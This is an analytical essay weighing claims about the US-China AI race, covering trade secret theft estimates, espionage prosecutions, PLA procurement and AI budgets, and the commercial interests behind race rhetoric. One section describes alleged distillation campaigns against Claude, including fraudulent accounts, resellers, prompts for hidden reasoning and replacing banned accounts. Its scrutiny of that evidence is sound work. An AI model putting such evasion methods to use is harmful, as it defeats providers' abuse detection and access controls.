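This is another imperfect proxy. A company may never license its most valuable secrets, in which case the $128.75 billion excludes them. The estimate also covers only theft across borders, whereas the commission's includes theft by Americans too. Even so, the two methods produce estimates that differ by a factor of roughly 90 to 260, so the total is very uncertain.

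The commission's figure is not limited to China or to AI. Trade secret theft can be entirely domestic, and one of the largest American cases, between Uber and Google's driverless-car sister company Waymo, ended in a $245 million settlement. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for 87% of the counterfeit goods that American customs officers seized, but almost all seized counterfeits are copies of trademarked products, which are not evidence of who has the better AI. Applying that 87% to the full $600 billion would give $522 billion of supposed Chinese theft, most of it derived from the assumption about GDP.

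A victim's dollar loss also doesn't measure what the thief gained. The best measurement of a thief's gain comes from Germany, where East German spies stole West German industrial technology for decades. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson compared the productivity of industries that received more and less of the stolen technology. Ciuriak and Ptashkina report their finding that spying had cut the average productivity gap between the two countries by 6.3 percentage points by the end of the Cold War. West Germany lost little because the two countries hardly competed in trade. East Germany used what it stole and narrowed the gap, so the case passes the third step, but East Germany remained far behind.

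Ciuriak and Ptashkina treat the German result as an upper limit because East Germany was unusually well placed to use West German secrets. AI could be an exception because a computer program can be copied perfectly, while a copied factory process has to work with new machines and new staff.

### What a count of cases measures

Another common kind of evidence is a list of prosecutions. The cases are real, and court records give details that estimates cannot, but the length of the list is a poor measure of how much theft occurs.

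The number of espionage cases can rise even when theft does not. Suppose spies steal 100 secrets every year and investigators detect 10 of the thefts. If the government hires more investigators and they detect 30, the number of cases triples. Changes in the law have a similar effect. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* reports that federal trade secret lawsuits rose from a pace of about 1,100 to about 1,400 after Congress passed a law in 2016 that made it easier for companies to sue in federal court. Some of the increase may reflect more theft, but a new right to sue would have produced more lawsuits even if theft had not increased.

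Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors to look for cases connected with China, so the share of the initiative's defendants with Chinese ties can't show what share of all thefts China commits. The department also did not publish a clear definition of which cases belonged to the initiative, so anyone compiling a list must decide whether to include academics whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese jobs but not of stealing technology.

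Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, was one such academic. Prosecutors said he had concealed his work at the Beijing University of Technology while using a NASA grant. The law firm Choate recounts that the jury could not agree after three days, and that the judge later acquitted him because the government had not proved intent. Hu would appear on a list of charges as a case of Chinese espionage, but the first of the three steps would remove him because the charges did not allege that he took any secrets.

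Lists of espionage cases also go out of date. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the Justice Department permanently dropped a case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, in July 2026, 15 years after it began. An American court had already sentenced Walter Liew to 15 years in prison in 2014 for selling Pangang the secrets behind a white pigment. Someone compiling a list could reasonably count this as a proven theft, a failed prosecution of the buyer, or both.

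Ding's case has caused the same problem more quickly. The number of convictions for AI-related economic espionage was zero in 2025, one in February 2026 and zero again that August, and the appeal could return it to one. None of these shifts reflects a change in what Ding did.

A short list of known cases would be just as poor evidence that theft is rare. Companies may never discover a theft, and as Passman told the Senate, those that do are often reluctant to report it because doing so could damage their reputation. Studies of known cases can show which methods thieves use and which companies are careless, but nobody can calculate a rate of theft from them without knowing how many cases investigators miss.

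### How one model learns from another

A lab can distill a rival's model without stealing any files. It pays for access to the model, called the teacher, and uses the answers to train its own model, called the student. In the simplest version, the lab writes many questions for the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to reproduce them word by word.

At each word, or more exactly each token, the student assigns a probability to what might come next. The training program then calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the student predicted the teacher's answer:

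loss = −Σ ln p(next token in the teacher's answer)

The correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 50%, but only 0.11 if the student gave it 90%. The program adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss, so that the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would.

A student model learns less from copying a teacher model's final answers than from copying the steps that lead to them. American labs therefore tend to hide their models' full reasoning, but a lab copying one of these models can ask it to write out how someone might have reached a given answer. The teacher can also act as a grader. The student attempts a problem many times, the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and training rewards the attempts that score well. Because the student practises on its own answers, it might even become better than the teacher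 at some tasks.

Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. A Fortune report (2026) on the accusations against Chinese labs raised the question of where industry standard practice begins. American developers' legal complaint is usually that customers broke the terms of service, which is different from proving that they stole a trade secret.

### Anthropic's accusation

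In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of copying its Claude models. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange messages with Claude more than 16 million times. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought it through resellers.

| Lab | Exchanges | Share | What Anthropic says it wanted |
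|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Reasoning, tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, and safe answers to politically sensitive questions |

The accounts' behaviour as a group revealed the campaigns, since an average of about 670 exchanges per account might look like the work of a busy programmer. The accounts sent many versions of the same prompt and concentrated on a few valuable skills. In DeepSeek's case, they also shared payment methods and had synchronised timing. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests, which made it harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

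Anthropic used internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies to work out who was behind the accounts. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

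An ordinary Claude user would also switch to a better model. Labs also send rivals' models thousands of repetitive prompts when they test them, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few enough that some might have been tests. But testing does not explain the requests for step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, or the use of Claude to score answers for training. If Anthropic's description is accurate, distillation is the most natural explanation.

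Anthropic published counts and examples but not the logs that would let an outsider check them. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. The account may still be true, because Anthropic would take a considerable risk by inventing evidence that other companies and the government could compare with their own records.

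None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. In 2025, responding to an earlier suspicion about OpenAI's models, DeepSeek told scientific reviewers that its R1 model had not learned from copies of OpenAI's reasoning. It acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text.

The White House has since accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as The Next Web reported in August. This accusation would independently support the labs' claims only if intelligence agencies had found the copying themselves, rather than relying on what the labs told the government. The sanctions of October 2026 don't help to decide this, because they concerned the files from Google. The Treasury imposed them under a law against the theft of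 trade secrets and announced them in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says the rapid progress of these labs depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. That is a claim about the third step, and 16 million exchanges don't establish it. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the two versions. The accused labs could do this, but they have no reason to publish the results.

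If the 16 million exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would contain 32 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 460 times as many. A lab could not build a frontier model from Claude's answers alone, and would still need a strong model to start from.

But a small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model considerably. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained several smaller models, made by Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 examples that R1 had generated or helped to produce. They became much better at mathematics and coding. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are far more than that, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 might be useful if the lab chose them well. So distillation is a plausible explanation of how Chinese labs improved their basic models, though a poor explanation of how they built them.

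MiniMax had the most exchanges of the three labs, but Moonshot had the best model, Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world that July. This counts against the simple theory that labs succeed by copying more, though Anthropic could report only the campaigns it had found against its own models.

Kimi K3's strengths fit the accusation better. Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign targeted coding, vision and the use of software tools, and Kimi K3 was strong at coding and office work but much weaker on very hard mathematics. But customers pay for coding and office work, so a lab that had never seen Claude's answers might well have concentrated on the same skills.

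Some people rely on a simpler clue, the name a model gives itself. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers might well pick up the name. But by then people had posted so many ChatGPT conversations online that any developer collecting web pages would have collected some. A year earlier, users who questioned Google's Gemini in Chinese found that it sometimes called itself Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, but few people concluded that Google owed its progress to Baidu. A wrong name shows that another model's text got into the training data, but not how much, whether the developer put it there deliberately, or whether it helped.

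Timing is slightly better evidence of copying. A lab can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, so a lab that only copied would always trail by at least the time it needs to collect the model's answers, train on them and release its own model. Chinese models have mostly trailed by several months, which is consistent with copying. But the same lag would appear if the labs were learning from published papers, hiring experienced researchers, or working on the same ideas with fewer chips.

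Anthropic banned accounts and tightened its checks on new customers in early 2026. If Moonshot had depended heavily on Claude and the measures had worked, its progress should have slowed. But Kimi K3, which appeared five months later, was on the existing trend for Chinese models. This is mild evidence against heavy dependence, though Moonshot could still have used answers it had already collected, found new accounts or switched to another American model.

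The strongest evidence that Chinese labs do more than copy is the work they published first. In 2024 DeepSeek described a way to compress the record that a model keeps of the text it has read so far, which makes long answers much cheaper to produce. The same year it introduced a training method in which a model writes several answers to one question and learns from those that beat the group's average. This removed the older method's need for a second large model to judge progress, and researchers in many countries have since adopted it. In January 2025 DeepSeek explained how R1 had learned to reason at length by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check. OpenAI had kept secret both its method for o1 and the model's full reasoning.

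A lab can't discover such methods by reading another model's answers, because the answers don't reveal how the model was built. American labs may have found some of the methods earlier without publishing them, so publishing first doesn't prove that DeepSeek was ahead. It does show that its researchers could solve hard problems without learning from another model. However, most of these methods make models cheaper to train and run, and a lab can do original work on efficiency while still using another model's answers to improve its own model's coding skills.

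Distillation has therefore probably helped Chinese labs, though more with skills such as coding than with their base models. Nobody outside the labs can say whether it has saved them one month or six months.

### What copying implies about a lead

If Chinese labs rely on copying, that could reassure people who worry that the United States is falling behind, because labs copy models that are better than their own. MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that its staff thought Claude was ahead, and their behaviour is stronger evidence than executives' speeches. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it says that people mistake quick Chinese progress for proof that export controls have failed.

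The reply is that a lead is worth less if rivals can copy it cheaply, and a rough estimate suggests they can. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, training once on the 32 billion tokens in the example would take about 6,000 chip-hours, or $12,000 at $2 an hour. Buying that much text from a leading American model at $15 per million tokens would cost $480,000. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, the total would be about $5 million. These sums leave out failed attempts, staff and the base model, but they are a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

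They also weaken Anthropic's argument that restricting chips limits copying because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. The argument is reasonable when the student model practises on thousands of difficult tasks, which takes a great deal of computing. It is much less convincing for plain imitation, where the heavy computing needed to produce the answers happens on the American company's own chips.

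The two views are compatible, since the first is about who is ahead now and the second about how long the lead will last. The value of a lead that rivals can copy depends on what the leader can do before they copy it. A company that sells coding assistants might earn back its investment in four months. If rivals could copy every new model within a week, the company would have much less reason to pay for the next one, and rivals would run out of new models to copy.

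A leading lab can also prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it inside the company. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, though it did so because of the model's hacking skills. If AI speeds up AI research as much as some people expect, a lab might gain more from using its best model privately than from selling it. Followers could then distill only older or weaker models. But the lab would give up revenue, and the country would lose some of the benefits of wide use, which many people consider the point of winning the race.

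Keeping a model private doesn't protect it from a thief who takes its parameters. A rival with the parameters would have the whole model at once, including skills nobody had thought to ask about, and would need only enough chips to run it. Parrack's doubts about the American lead rest partly on this kind of theft. Ding's files described the machines that train models but included no model, so his case is not evidence that such a theft has happened. It does suggest that a competent spy inside a lab would have a fair chance of stealing one.

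## Claims about military AI

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that America had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". DW reported that he also called the outcome "a done deal". People took notice because he had spent three years at the Pentagon and had seen secret material.

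Most of Chaillan's reasons were about the Pentagon. According to TWZ's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race*, he complained that it put majors and lieutenant colonels with no experience of computing in charge of systems for up to four million users. He called some of the government's cyber defences "kindergarten level" and said he had wasted much of his time on basic repairs. He also objected to Google's reluctance to work with the military, and to debates about AI ethics. He was well placed to make these complaints, but they don't show how far China's military AI has advanced.

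He said much less about China. He mentioned its large, hardworking population and its companies' willingness to work for the state, but in these interviews he named no Chinese military system that outperformed an American one. He told The Washington Times (2021) that technology workers who disliked the US military "don't see the classified stuff we see".

Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, presumably saw classified material too, and he said it was "absolutely not true" that China led in military AI. Iyer was defending an organisation he helped run, and he gave no measurements either. The two insiders had reached opposite conclusions, and the public could check neither, much as during the missile gap. That July, Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, had said the Pentagon had more than 600 AI efforts under way, but a count of projects does not show that any of them works.

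Chaillan soon retreated. He told The Washington Times that "we have not lost the war", and a few days later he denied ever saying it was lost and wrote that America would lose if it didn't wake up. This claim is hard to reconcile with "a done deal", but it is easier to defend. The Decoder reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) still share some of his complaints. They see slow procurement and the Pentagon's conflicts with AI companies such as Anthropic as American weaknesses, but think the United States keeps an advantage in computing power and operational experience.

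### What Chinese procurement notices contain

The best public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from procurement notices that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post online. A request for proposals describes what a unit wants and invites companies to bid. An award notice names the winner and often the price. Researchers at CSET have collected tens of thousands of these documents and searched them for AI.

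The notices contain few technical details, and some titles are deliberately vague. One university won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm".

Secrecy removes much more of the evidence. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) drew on 66,207 purchasing notices from 2020 gathered by CSET, a quarter of which the PLA had classified as confidential or secret. The most sensitive purchases probably never appear in any such collection. The latest study, *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers more than 9,000 requests, none of them for a major weapons system, though the PLA is certainly buying those.

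The PLA seems to publish the rest partly to attract companies that have never worked for it, so the notices are likely to overstate how much of the PLA's AI comes from new suppliers. They are also hard to check. The requests that Probasco and colleagues quote are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual documents because the material is sensitive.

Researchers also have to decide which notices concern AI. In 2021 they searched for 14 keywords and found 523 contracts, then removed 180 that didn't belong. A search for the Chinese word for "learning" had returned contracts for military education as well as machine learning. For the later studies, CSET used longer keyword lists and an OpenAI model. When the two disagreed about an award notice, a person decided. The definition is broad and includes hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI, so a drone can count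 even if a human flies it.

### What the PLA has been buying

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) looks at who wins Chinese military AI contracts.

| | Fedasiuk and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues | Probasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of notices | April–November 2020 | January 2023–December 2024 | January 2023–December 2024 |
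| Kind of notice | Awards | Awards | Requests |
| AI-related notices | 343 | 2,857 | Over 9,000 |
| Notices with a price | 205 | 2,090 | Not counted |
| Average price | $240,000 | $256,000 | Mostly small |

The table's two monthly figures, 43 and 119 awards, can't be reliably compared because the researchers collected the two sets differently and defined AI differently. Comparing the same months within one study is safer. From May to December, the number of awards rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this an increase of 16%, but it is 20%. The disclosed value rose by 12.5%, to $183 million. These figures show growth in the awards the PLA publishes, but part of that growth could come from publishing a larger share of what it buys.

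The PLA's main type of supplier depends on whether one counts companies or money. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report being state-owned, and they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But state-owned companies' contracts were larger, averaging $747,000 compared with $170,000 for nontraditional vendors. State-owned companies received about 63% of the disclosed money that went to the 338, and nontraditional vendors received 26%.

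This gives some support to Chaillan's remark that Chinese companies work readily with their military, but less than it appears to. The researchers relied on what companies say about themselves, and they expect that many of the nontraditional vendors have hidden or informal ties to the state. They also can't tell whether these companies became suppliers because of Beijing's policy of *military-civil fusion*, which encourages civilian firms to supply the armed forces, since some may simply have wanted the contracts.

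Many of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues describe were for software to help commanders make decisions, or for ways to detect American ships and submarines. Others were for deepfakes, face recognition, and tools that recover deleted data from phones. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The budgets were mostly small and the deadlines often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas and expected some to fail.

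A unit that asks for software to control 80 aircraft either doesn't have it yet or wants something better than it has. It is therefore a mistake to read these requests as a list of Chinese capabilities. The researchers also warn that they don't know whether the PLA adopted anything from these projects.

### Bought, fielded and working in combat

Claims about military AI can be about whether a military has bought a system, whether its troops have it, or whether it works in a war. The earlier claims can be true when the later ones are false, and there is less public evidence for the later ones.

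The award notices are good evidence that the PLA has bought AI products, but they don't prove that the products were delivered, much less that they work well. Other reporting covers research that comes before any purchase. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence purposes. This shows that there is research with a military aim, and perhaps that the researchers thought the American models were worth learning from, but not that any military unit has the resulting AI.

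The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress, is the fullest official source on what the PLA has in service. The department warns in its summary that China is accelerating its development of military AI, but the detailed passage is much less dramatic. Chinese companies were delivering AI products to the PLA in 2024, and at that year's Zhuhai air show they displayed drones that could supposedly swarm or accompany piloted jets. The department judged the advertised AI features either "aspirational" or "modest". The unmanned systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them a lot of other help.

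The Pentagon usually gains from describing a strong rival, so its low opinion of these products is somewhat more credible. But the report's preface praises improved relations with Beijing, and an administration with that aim may have preferred a calmer tone. The assessment also covers 2024, and AI changes quickly, so it may be out of date. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA prominently displayed drones and autonomous combat aircraft. The parade showed that the machines exist, but not how much they can do without a human operator.

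The best evidence of AI in use comes from outside conventional warfare. The Defense Department reports that hackers linked to the Chinese state have used AI to study networks, trick people and refine their commands. It also describes Spamouflage, an online influence campaign linked to China's Ministry of Public Security, whose accounts tried to spread a deepfake of the Philippine president taking drugs. So some Chinese state bodies do use AI against foreign targets, but this is little help in judging whether an autonomous submarine would find its target.

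China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so there is no evidence of how its military AI performs in one. The nearest substitute is evidence about the force that would use it. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military personnel and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, including people who had encountered the PLA at sea, in the air and on land. They conclude that China is a formidable opponent that could still struggle in wartime. Each unit has a political commissar as well as a commander, which could slow decisions, and the PLA may have trouble hitting targets it didn't plan for.

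AI might help with the second problem, but it would do less about corruption, which according to Jones and colleagues includes defective equipment and falsified training certificates and evaluations. If officers fake the evaluation of a new AI system, the Chinese government may not know whether the system works. Jones and colleagues looked specifically for weaknesses, to balance other studies that focus on Chinese strengths, so their list gives an incomplete picture, as a list of new weapons would.

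The same test should apply to American systems. In December 2020 the Air Force let AI control the sensors and navigation of a U-2 spy plane, which it called a first for any US military system. The trial succeeded, but citing it as proof of an American lead in war would skip the same two steps.

### What Chinese military writers admit

Chinese military writers use the phrase "peace disease" for a force that has gone soft after decades without a war. They also worry about AI. CSET has reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, in which defence experts describe technical obstacles to using AI in war. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The PLA has also had difficulty getting some kinds of data, such as the radar signatures a weapon needs to recognise its targets,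 partly because it has so little operational experience.

According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also doesn't fully trust its own officers' judgment and hopes that AI will make up for it. Its requests for decision software, usually read as a sign of ambition, may therefore also be a sign that the PLA thinks its commanders need help.

It is hard to know how far to trust such admissions. A laboratory that reports a shortage of radar data may be hoping for money to collect some, just as the US Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet. Even if the PLA buys what a writer said it lacked, the writer may have been persuasive rather than right. Censorship also limits Chinese journals to faults that the authorities allow people to discuss, so the worst may be missing.

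Foreign observers provide a better check because they don't compete for Chinese funds. The concerns about officers look fairly candid, since Jones and colleagues independently found problems with command. The complaints about data have less outside support but are plausible, because a military that hasn't fought for decades would have little combat data.

A Chinese analyst who read Chaillan's interviews might conclude that the Pentagon was hopeless, and could quote a senior insider as evidence. The complaints were sincere, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a measure of American strength. Americans who collect Chinese complaints can make the same mistake, and then feel safer than they should. The opposite mistake is to take Chinese optimism literally. For example, two PLA logistics officers predicted that big data and cloud computing would make large stockpiles unnecessary, but this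 was a hope about future wars rather than a description of China's current logistics.

### Comparing military AI budgets

Neither country publishes a figure for military AI that matches the other's. CSET concluded in 2021 that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and that its investment was "roughly equivalent" to the American military's. Fedasiuk and colleagues got the first figure by estimating the PLA's equipment budget and multiplying it by the share of public contracts that concerned AI:

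$86 billion × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion

The formula treats the 1.9% as a share of the money, but it is a share of the number of contracts. The notices covered everything from toilet seats to combat drones. Suppose 2 in every 100 contracts are for AI and cost $240,000 each, while the other 98 average $2.4 million. AI would account for only 0.2% of the money, or about $175 million a year. The researchers call $1.6 billion a floor because secret projects and research would add to it. They may be right, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it. The prices they could see add up to about $49 million over eight months.

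For an upper limit they used an earlier CSET estimate of $2.7 billion for defence-related AI research in 2018. For the United States in 2020, they cited estimates of $0.8–1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7–3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Which country spends more depends on whether the second American figure counts:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI only, on the American side | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |
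| AI and autonomous systems on both sides | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because 35% of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. It shows the United States ahead or, at best for China, the two countries about level. The South China Morning Post reported on the study and said that China might be spending as much as the United States or more. It also wrote that only 22 of the PLA's 273 known AI suppliers were free of American trade restrictions, when the researchers had found that only about 22 were under restrictions.

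If Alexandr Wang meant military spending, his claim that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States can be tested against the same ranges. The highest Chinese figure is 3.4 times the lowest American figure for AI alone. If both countries' figures include autonomous systems, China would be spending between a third as much as the United States and slightly more.

More recent figures are even harder to compare. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The only recent Chinese total is the $535.5 million in disclosed awards that McFaul and colleagues found for 2023 and 2024 together. The American figure is a request for a whole programme, while the Chinese one covers only the disclosed part of some public contracts, so the annual ratio of about seven to one is not a reliable measure of how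 much more America spends.

China's overall military budget doesn't help much in estimating its military AI spending either. The US Department of Defense estimates that China spent $304–377 billion on defence in 2024, compared with the $231 billion China announced. The $73 billion gap between the low and high estimates is about 40 times the Pentagon's AI request for that year. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* described a consultancy's estimate that China had spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the United States. That estimate covers all military equipment, including ships and aircraft, and gives no share for AI. Multiplying it by the old 1.9% would make Chinese military AI spending appear to have nearly doubled to $3 billion, even with no evidence of new AI contracts.

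## Who makes the claim and what they gain

Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which sold services to the Pentagon, when he told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Transformer reports that it read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Wang may have believed all of it, but few readers could check claims about Chinese AI for themselves, so they had to decide how far to trust someone who would profit if they agreed.

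### One rivalry, many policies

Companies that agree the United States must beat China want different policies from the US government. The claims and policies in this table come mainly from Transformer. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

| Speaker | What it says about the rivalry | Policy it wants | What it could gain |
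|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports | Chinese competitors with fewer chips |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports | More sales to China |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over authoritarian Chinese AI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | More computing power, a large customer, more training data |
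| Palantir and Scale AI | Whoever puts AI into its armed forces best will win | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI | Defence contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for one Scale AI deal |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Chinese dominance is the greatest risk from AI | Fewer state laws on AI | Lower costs for the companies it owns shares in |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it would lose no Chinese customers under tighter chip controls, while Nvidia would lose sales. Their positions fit their interests, but those interests don't explain everything either company says. Anthropic's chief executive has also proposed legal limits on how fast AI is developed, which would bind Anthropic.

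OpenAI asked for the widest range of policies. Its 2025 comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules, among other things. The argument has some merit, since American labs would be at a disadvantage if only their rivals could train on every book. But the size of that disadvantage depends on how much those books improve a model, not on China's intentions.

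The rivalry can be real without justifying any particular policy. ArcaMax quotes an observer who accepts that "the competition itself is real" but thinks people use it to advance policies that should be judged on their merits. Representative Brett Guthrie even brought up China at a hearing on broadband permits.

### Paid promotion

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Checking that forecast would require estimating how long the safety tests would delay a model and comparing the delay with the American lead, which evaluators measure in months. The governor vetoed the bill, though not necessarily because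 of the argument about China.

Lobbyists think warnings about losing to China persuade policymakers. According to Responsible Statecraft, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that when he mentions China, policymakers who favour regulation come round to wanting American companies to win. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

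Build American AI ran the best-documented campaign of 2026. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums) whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, Build American AI wants federal rules on AI instead of state ones and, as a nonprofit, doesn't have to disclose its own donors.

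In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video spreading Build American AI's message about China. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that Lorenz learned of the campaign when one agency, SM4, tried to recruit her. An SM4 employee said the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting Chinese progress as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested topics.

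Build American AI launched a $10 million campaign for national AI rules. That sum would pay for 2,000 such videos, but the group has not said how much of it went to influencers. By August the group had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.

Other influencers used the race to argue for selling chips to China. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely been paid" to share articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. It based this on the links in their posts, which sent readers through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, with a code for the influencer and the campaign. Older links from the marketing firm Urban Legend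 had used the same address, and many of the newer links carried a tag with the firm's name. One article praised the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours of publication.

This is good evidence that Urban Legend organised the posts, but weaker evidence about who paid for them. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. The links don't identify a client for the articles about Nvidia, and other people who favour chip sales could have paid for those. The headline of Radauskas (2026), *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, leaves out the word "likely". Model Republic also has an interest, since it is connected to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. It did publish its data for others to check.

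### Officials who gain from a lead

An agency can cite a threat to argue for a bigger budget, and an administration can cite a lead to claim credit for its policies. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart announced that the model was far behind American ones at hacking. CAISI belongs to an administration that had promised global dominance in AI, so the finding suited it. The British institute had less reason to flatter American companies, so its involvement makes the scores more credible. An official interest is more likely to affect which results an agency publicises than the scores themselves. Both institutes test hacking routinely, but anyone who heard only about hacking would not have known that Kimi K3 came second in the world on a private test of office work.

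When DeepSeek released R1, a strong Chinese model, in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used it to defend the administration. He said it proved Trump was right to revoke President Biden's order on AI safety, which he said had hamstrung American companies. He probably wouldn't have defended the order if R1 had been weak.

Sacks made a similar argument after leaving the job. *People around the world see a winner on AI* quotes him saying in June 2026 that if Washington set up a system like drug approval for AI models, "we could lose this AI race to China". About a month earlier, a White House economic adviser had said the administration was considering such a system, so the warning was partly aimed at his former colleagues.

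Some officials also have ties to the companies in the table. According to Transformer, Sacks has invested in Palantir, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's technology appointees, was a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, who said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, has advised Palantir's chief executive. Such ties may affect whose arguments an official hears most often, but they don't show that anyone lied.

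### Critics have backers too

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which appear to have helped shape Biden's policy of restricting China's chips. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Its money has supported both people who treated the race as urgent and Transformer, which calls it overstated, so a grant from it is a poor guide to the recipient's conclusions.

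Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, an American political group that plans to back candidates through its own two super PACs. Like Build American AI, Public First doesn't have to name its donors. Pixel Envy describes the two groups as fighting over whether OpenAI or Anthropic gets to write the rules, and notes that both treat Chinese AI as a threat.

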